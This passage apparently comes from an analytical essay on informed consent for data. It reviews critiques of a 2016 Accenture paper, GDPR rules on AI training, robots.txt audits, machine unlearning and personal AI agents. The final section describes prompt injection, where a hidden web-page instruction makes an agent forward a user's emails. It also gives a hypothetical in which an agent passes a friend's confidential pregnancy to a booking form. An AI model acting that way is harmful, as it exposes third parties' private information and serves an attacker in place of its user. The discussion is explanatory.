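One of the sharper criticisms came from Jennifer King, then director of consumer privacy at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, at an online "data salon" that Tiell helped to host in May 2020. Accenture and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, held the event. According to Scott (2020), in *Event recap*, King argued that consent agreements obstruct informed decisions and do little more than shield companies from liability, and that there are too many of them, changing too often, for anyone to keep up. King concluded that adjusting the system will not be enough and that it needs to be replaced.

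King described several alternatives that had come out of research and forums. One was a personal software agent that would manage people's privacy for them, much as a password manager handles passwords. Another was the data trust, which would move control of data from individuals to a community. Legal limits on surveillance in public places also had support, as did an independent body to develop measures of harm.

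Petroni and Long could reply that much of their advice goes beyond notices, and that some of these alternatives still need consent. People have to instruct a software agent, and someone has to decide whose data goes into a trust. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Participants in the discussion noted that a data trust might pool data indefinitely and abandon purpose limitation, the European rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. But their reply doesn't answer an argument for legal limits on surveillance, which would protect people whether or not they had consented.

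A deeper objection is that people cannot consent meaningfully when they have so little power over those who collect and use their data. Diehm and colleagues reached this conclusion after interviewing five people in the United States and Britain who worked with underrepresented communities, among them a criminal defence lawyer and an anti-harassment campaigner. One interviewee pointed out that anyone who opts in is also consenting on behalf of others, such as the friends in their address book.

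Five interviews cannot show how common such harm is, and the researchers accepted what people told them without checking it. The point about friends holds without a survey, but the paper's remedies hardly address it, because a friend who never used the service has no agreement to renew. The report also warns that an institution may change after people have consented. The campaigner worried that large technology companies would buy up the alternatives, and mentioned Fitbit, the fitness-tracker maker that Google was then acquiring. Petroni and Long could answer that a new owner is the kind of change that should trigger a fresh request for consent, but this would work only if the duty to ask also bound the buyer.

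### Trust without an enforcer

Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, examine the genre the paper belongs to. Between 2014 and 2019 they interviewed people in the industry and its critics, did fieldwork inside technology firms, and attended public events. They cite Accenture's twelve guidelines as an example of ethics that firms use to build consumer trust, and argue that seeking trust may be premature without strong regulation to make firms trustworthy. Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, a British campaigning organisation, told them that much of the debate was about "how do we avoid regulation".

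They also object that Accenture's principles hold the individual data scientist responsible but not the organisation. This is only partly fair, because the last two guidelines call for ethical review and governance, and Petroni and Long wrote their plans for whole companies. But they are right that such codes don't help when the business model is the problem. Staff at Cambridge Analytica and Global Science Research, which together made Facebook users' data available for targeting American voters in 2016, said they had respected research ethics and privacy in their own part of the work.

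The most independent arrangement Taylor and Dencik describe was the ethics committee of DeepMind Health, a Google company that handled British patients' records. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside researchers. They publicly questioned whether the company could stop Google's parent, Alphabet, from using the data for profit. The committee ended in 2018, when Google absorbed DeepMind Health.

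Petroni and Long base their case on trust and loyalty. They expect companies that explain how they share data to win users who are willing to take a measured risk for better or cheaper services. They offer no test of their plans and name no outside body to enforce them. A defender could answer that the paper is a practical guide that readers could start using before any new law took effect, and that managers often need a commercial reason to act. Business partners can also enforce standards through contracts. In Accenture's 2016 survey, 94 percent of organisations had to meet requirements for ethical data handling beyond their own. A later regulator would also find the chart of data handlers and the list of harms very useful.

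These are reasonable answers, but customers can withdraw their loyalty only over practices they notice. If an insurer never offers a fitness customer a policy, the customer may not learn that exercise data was the reason, so the fitness company loses no trust by sharing it. The iPhone reminders, by contrast, made hidden tracking visible, and Apple imposed them on developers, some of whom feared that frequent reminders would put people off their apps. With privacy labels, Apple and Google left the reporting to developers, and the results are much worse. An outside enforcer therefore seems to matter more than Petroni and Long allow, but a phone maker can enforce rules only for what happens on the phone. It cannot see what the fitness company and the insurer do with the data on their own servers.

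## What does the argument imply for data used by AI?

Tiell continued to write about consent after 2016, but increasingly as part of how an organisation governs AI. According to SAS's *The Future of AI Governance*, he founded Accenture's practice in data ethics and responsible innovation in 2018. In 2019, Accenture and Northeastern University's ethics institute published *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, a guide by the philosophers Ronald Sandler and John Basl. Its back page lists Tiell as Accenture's contact. One endnote cites "Informed consent and data in motion" to support giving employees tools and incentives to spot troubling uses of data. Sandler and Basl therefore knew the paper, but one endnote is not evidence that it shaped their guide.

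Sandler and Basl treat informed consent as a "core principle", a rule that protects more basic values such as autonomy, and they have a committee decide whether a project satisfies it. They suggest that project teams explain how they will keep data from being used in other projects "without review". Petroni and Long would instead have the company go back to the people who disclosed the data. A committee has an advantage, since it can study a technical design that no customer would read. But the company decides whether its committee can block a project or only comment on it, and in 2019 no data ethics committee had a record of working well.

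Tiell and Pesce Ares (2022) treat consent similarly in *Principles to practice*, written when both worked at Accenture. They offer 14 "value spectrums", each ranking one aim above another, and one puts "informed consensual use of data" above "exploratory use". Training a general-purpose AI model is a highly exploratory use. Yet they also say that a company's position on a spectrum matters less than the deliberation behind it, so a company could choose exploratory use after deliberating and still follow their method.

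Their next paper is much stricter. Tiell and Pesce Ares (2024), in *Policy on a Spectrum*, arrange policies from a minimum to the strongest ethical stance, and new consent for each new purpose is the minimum. They also want:

- a record, attached to the data, of how and when a person consented
- consent each time data passes to an organisation with separate governance
- opt-outs that reach back to data already collected, even if the company then has to rework a model trained on it
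- the option of handing consent decisions to a proxy, which may be a person or an algorithm
- "educated consent" where AI could alter the course of someone's life, as when one failed screening by a recruitment vendor shuts a candidate out of several employers

Some of the wording closely follows the twelve guidelines of 2016, which is unsurprising because Tiell ran that project. The endnotes do not cite the consent paper. The scheme also has a gap, because a company that sells data needs the disclosers' consent, but one that sells a model trained on the data need only tell the buyer about matters such as known biases and rules for use.

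By May 2025 Tiell was global head of AI governance advisory at the software company SAS. SAS quoted him calling AI governance "a driver of growth" in its announcement of a tool that scores companies on oversight, compliance, operations and culture. The announcement does not mention consent. The emphasis had clearly moved from the person who discloses data to the organisation that holds it, though a product announcement is poor evidence that Tiell had changed his mind.

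In his latest known statement, a prediction in SAS's *Government AI predictions for 2026* (2025), Tiell expects public agencies to build "AI mentors" from the documented expertise of senior staff. He also expects some workers who fear replacement to write poor material on purpose, which he calls sabotage. Reusing staff documents this way is also a consent problem, because the staff wrote them to do their jobs and may have had no say in the new use.

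### Training as a new purpose

Under the minimum rule in the 2024 paper, a company would have to ask for consent again before training a model on data it had collected for something else. European law is more permissive. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing data in Article 6 of the GDPR, although Tiell and Pesce Ares write that the article requires people to opt in before any processing.

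Under purpose limitation, whether training is compatible with the original purpose depends on how closely the two are linked, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. The company also needs a separate legal ground, and for AI training it usually claims "legitimate interests". For that ground to apply, the interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. People can object, but the company does not need their consent first.

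The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It accepted that legitimate interests can cover developing a model, depending on the facts. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect, including whether their data was public, where the company got it, and whether they knew it was online. A company can improve its case with safeguards, such as an unconditional opt-out that people can use before training starts. The Board expressly left out the rule on compatibility of purposes, which is the one closest to Petroni and Long's concern.

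Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts became the main test. In June 2024 noyb, the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 European countries against Meta's plan to train AI on users' data unless they objected, arguing that Meta should ask people to opt in. Meta paused the plan that month, then announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with adults' public posts and comments, and with people's conversations with its chatbot. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused in urgent proceedings on 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to start. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive means that would work as well. It also gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

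Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2012 could not have expected any of this. But Meta knew who its users were and could write to them, just as the fitness company could have contacted its customers before sharing data with an insurer. It could therefore have followed Petroni and Long's advice to renew consent in a new context. Instead, Meta sent notices and treated silence as permission, which the court accepted. Opting out also does little for people who appear in other users' posts, since Meta warned that it might still process information about them that someone else had shared.

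In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further in the same direction, with a GDPR article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. People would have an unconditional right to object to this use of their data. Companies would still have to apply the balancing test and get consent where other laws require it.

One of the 2016 guidelines calls for consent to "application-specific uses", which fits AI training badly because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of applications. A company can tell people that it will train a model on their posts, but not what everyone will later do with the model. Consent on those terms is close to the broad consent people give to biobanks, but without an ethics board's oversight.

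### What websites permit

Most training text comes from websites whose authors have no account with the AI developer, so the developer cannot send them a notice. The nearest thing to consent is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the parts that automated programs called crawlers should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, and according to the technical standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

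The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, audited these signals in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced changes to robots.txt and terms of service at about 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample included nearly 4,000 of the largest sources and 10,000 others chosen at random. Within a year, from 2023 to 2024, sites used robots.txt to close off at least 5 percent of all the text in C4 and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

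The gap between 5 and 45 percent is partly due to the tools sites use. Terms of service can allow search engines but forbid AI training, while robots.txt was designed to restrict crawlers by name rather than by purpose. To refuse training through robots.txt, a site had to know the name of every company's crawler, and the audit found that sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers far more often than other developers'. A site's robots.txt and terms of service also frequently contradicted each other.

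Newer signals let website owners specify how their data may be used. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced a format that lets owners allow or refuse search, use in AI-generated answers and AI training separately. This is much closer to what Petroni and Long wanted, though crawlers can ignore it as easily as the old file.

Better signals would still leave two problems. First, C4 comes from a copy of the web made in April 2019, so a site's refusal in 2024 did not remove anything from copies that developers already had. Second, the site's owner decides what crawlers may collect, even when other people wrote the pages. A patient who described an illness on a forum does not control its robots.txt, and the forum may license its archive against the patient's wishes or block crawlers the patient would have welcomed. The 2016 paper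 advises renewing consent, which is nearly impossible here because the developer does not know whom to ask. Developers can still preserve provenance, and doing so is more useful than before. If a developer records where and when it collected each page, and what the site permitted that day, it can at least leave the page out of the next model when the permission changes.

### Taking data back out of a model

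Distributed deletion requires each organisation to find and erase its copy of the data. A trained model usually contains no such copy. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, a little with each example to improve its predictions. One person's record affects many parameters, and other records affect the same ones. Deleting the record from the training data afterwards doesn't change the parameters, so the model may still be able to reproduce parts of the record, particularly if the text appeared many times.

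The law is unsettled on how far withdrawal of consent reaches. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a company can argue that training it finished before the withdrawal remains lawful. But the right to erasure may apply to a model that itself contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that models are not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal training data from it, or obtaining such data through ordinary queries, must be insignificant.

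The certain way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that record. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is far too expensive, though a developer can save up requests until it trains the next version. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster method, in which the developer splits the data into separate portions, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only the model trained on that record. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image task. The developer also has to set up the method before training begins, and developers do not normally build large language models this way.

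Other methods of machine unlearning adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight of them on language models trained on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most of the methods stopped the models from repeating the text, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage, which lets an outsider tell from a model's behaviour which texts someone had tried to remove. The models also got worse at other tasks, and the methods worked poorly for larger or repeated removals.

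Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found another weakness in unlearning methods the same year. Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to protect their general abilities kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After the researchers rounded the parameters to four bits, the models kept 83 percent. The methods had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding mostly undid the change. A company could therefore test its model, honestly report that it had removed someone's data, and then restore much of it by rounding the parameters for release.

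Regulators have sometimes ordered the whole model destroyed. The best-known case is Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photographs. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the company kept photographs it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. It also extracted millions of faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the photographs of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photographs. The European Data Protection Board likewise says regulators may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data if milder measures are not enough.

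Such an order removes the benefit of the misuse, which unlearning might not. But it is too severe for an ordinary withdrawal, where one person out of millions changes their mind and the company did nothing wrong. Tiell and Pesce Ares say that a retroactive opt-out "may trigger a refactoring" of the model, but they do not say how a company would do this or who would pay for it.

Many systems would do better to keep personal data out of the model's parameters. Tiell's AI mentors would use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents in a store and gives them to the model with the question. Tiell speaks of "training" these systems on staff documents, but the documents can stay in the store. If an employee withdraws a document, the agency deletes it and the system can no longer look it up, although passages from it may remain in old answers and logs.

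Causeit's advice to plan for withdrawal matters more for AI, because a developer who has not prepared may be able to honor a withdrawal only by training a new model. Distributed deletion is no longer sufficient, however, because even a complete chart of who holds the data would not show its influence on a model. Once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, it also cannot recall them.

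### An agent with access to someone's accounts

Personal agents are AI programs that carry out tasks in a user's email, calendar and other accounts. A single request can put data in motion across several companies.

Suppose Maya asks her agent to book dinner with her friend Ana. Maya has already connected her accounts, probably through OAuth, the standard behind most "allow access" screens. Her email provider asked her to approve what the agent could do, such as read her messages, and she agreed. The provider issued a token, a string of characters that the agent presents with each request. The token limits which data the agent can reach and usually expires, but it typically doesn't specify a purpose, so an agent allowed to read email to book a dinner can read all of it.

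The agent searches Maya's messages for Ana's tastes and finds one in which Ana says that she can't eat raw fish because she is pregnant, and that nobody else knows. It then mentions the pregnancy on a restaurant's booking form. Maya gave the agent permission to read the message, but Ana, who had told her in confidence, did not. The booking company now has information about Ana's health, under terms that the agent accepted and neither woman has read.

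If Maya disconnects the agent the next day, her email provider cancels the token and the agent can't read anything new. But the booking company keeps its note, because the token controlled access only to Maya's mailbox, not to information that had already left it.

Permission can also fail earlier, if a web page contains a hidden instruction for the agent to forward Maya's emails to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the email provider sees a valid token and cannot tell that the instruction did not come from Maya.

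The specification for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI programs to other services, requires applications to get the user's explicit consent before exposing their data to a service or using a tool on their behalf. According to the specification, the protocol itself cannot enforce this requirement. An application that did ask at every step would bring back the problem of cookie banners.

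Tiell and Pesce Ares would let the agent decide for her. After an initial opt-in, their proxy makes consent choices, provided the user can see the delegation and withdraw it at any time. One advantage is that software can read every word of a contract, which almost no person does. But Maya's agent has no authority from Ana, and a proxy that is also meant to complete the booking may accept poor terms to do so. Tiell and Pesce Ares also propose that the delegation follow the data as it changes hands. In this case the booking company would have to receive a record of Ana's wishes along with the note and then obey it, so the scheme works only if the company it is meant to restrain cooperates.

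Clearer consent language, a large part of the 2016 advice, helps least with agents. Even if the email provider's screen were written in perfectly plain English, Maya would not know what the agent was going to find or where it would send it. The old guideline to disclose the minimum works much better. If the agent had written only "no raw fish for one guest", it would have arranged the same dinner without revealing Ana's secret.
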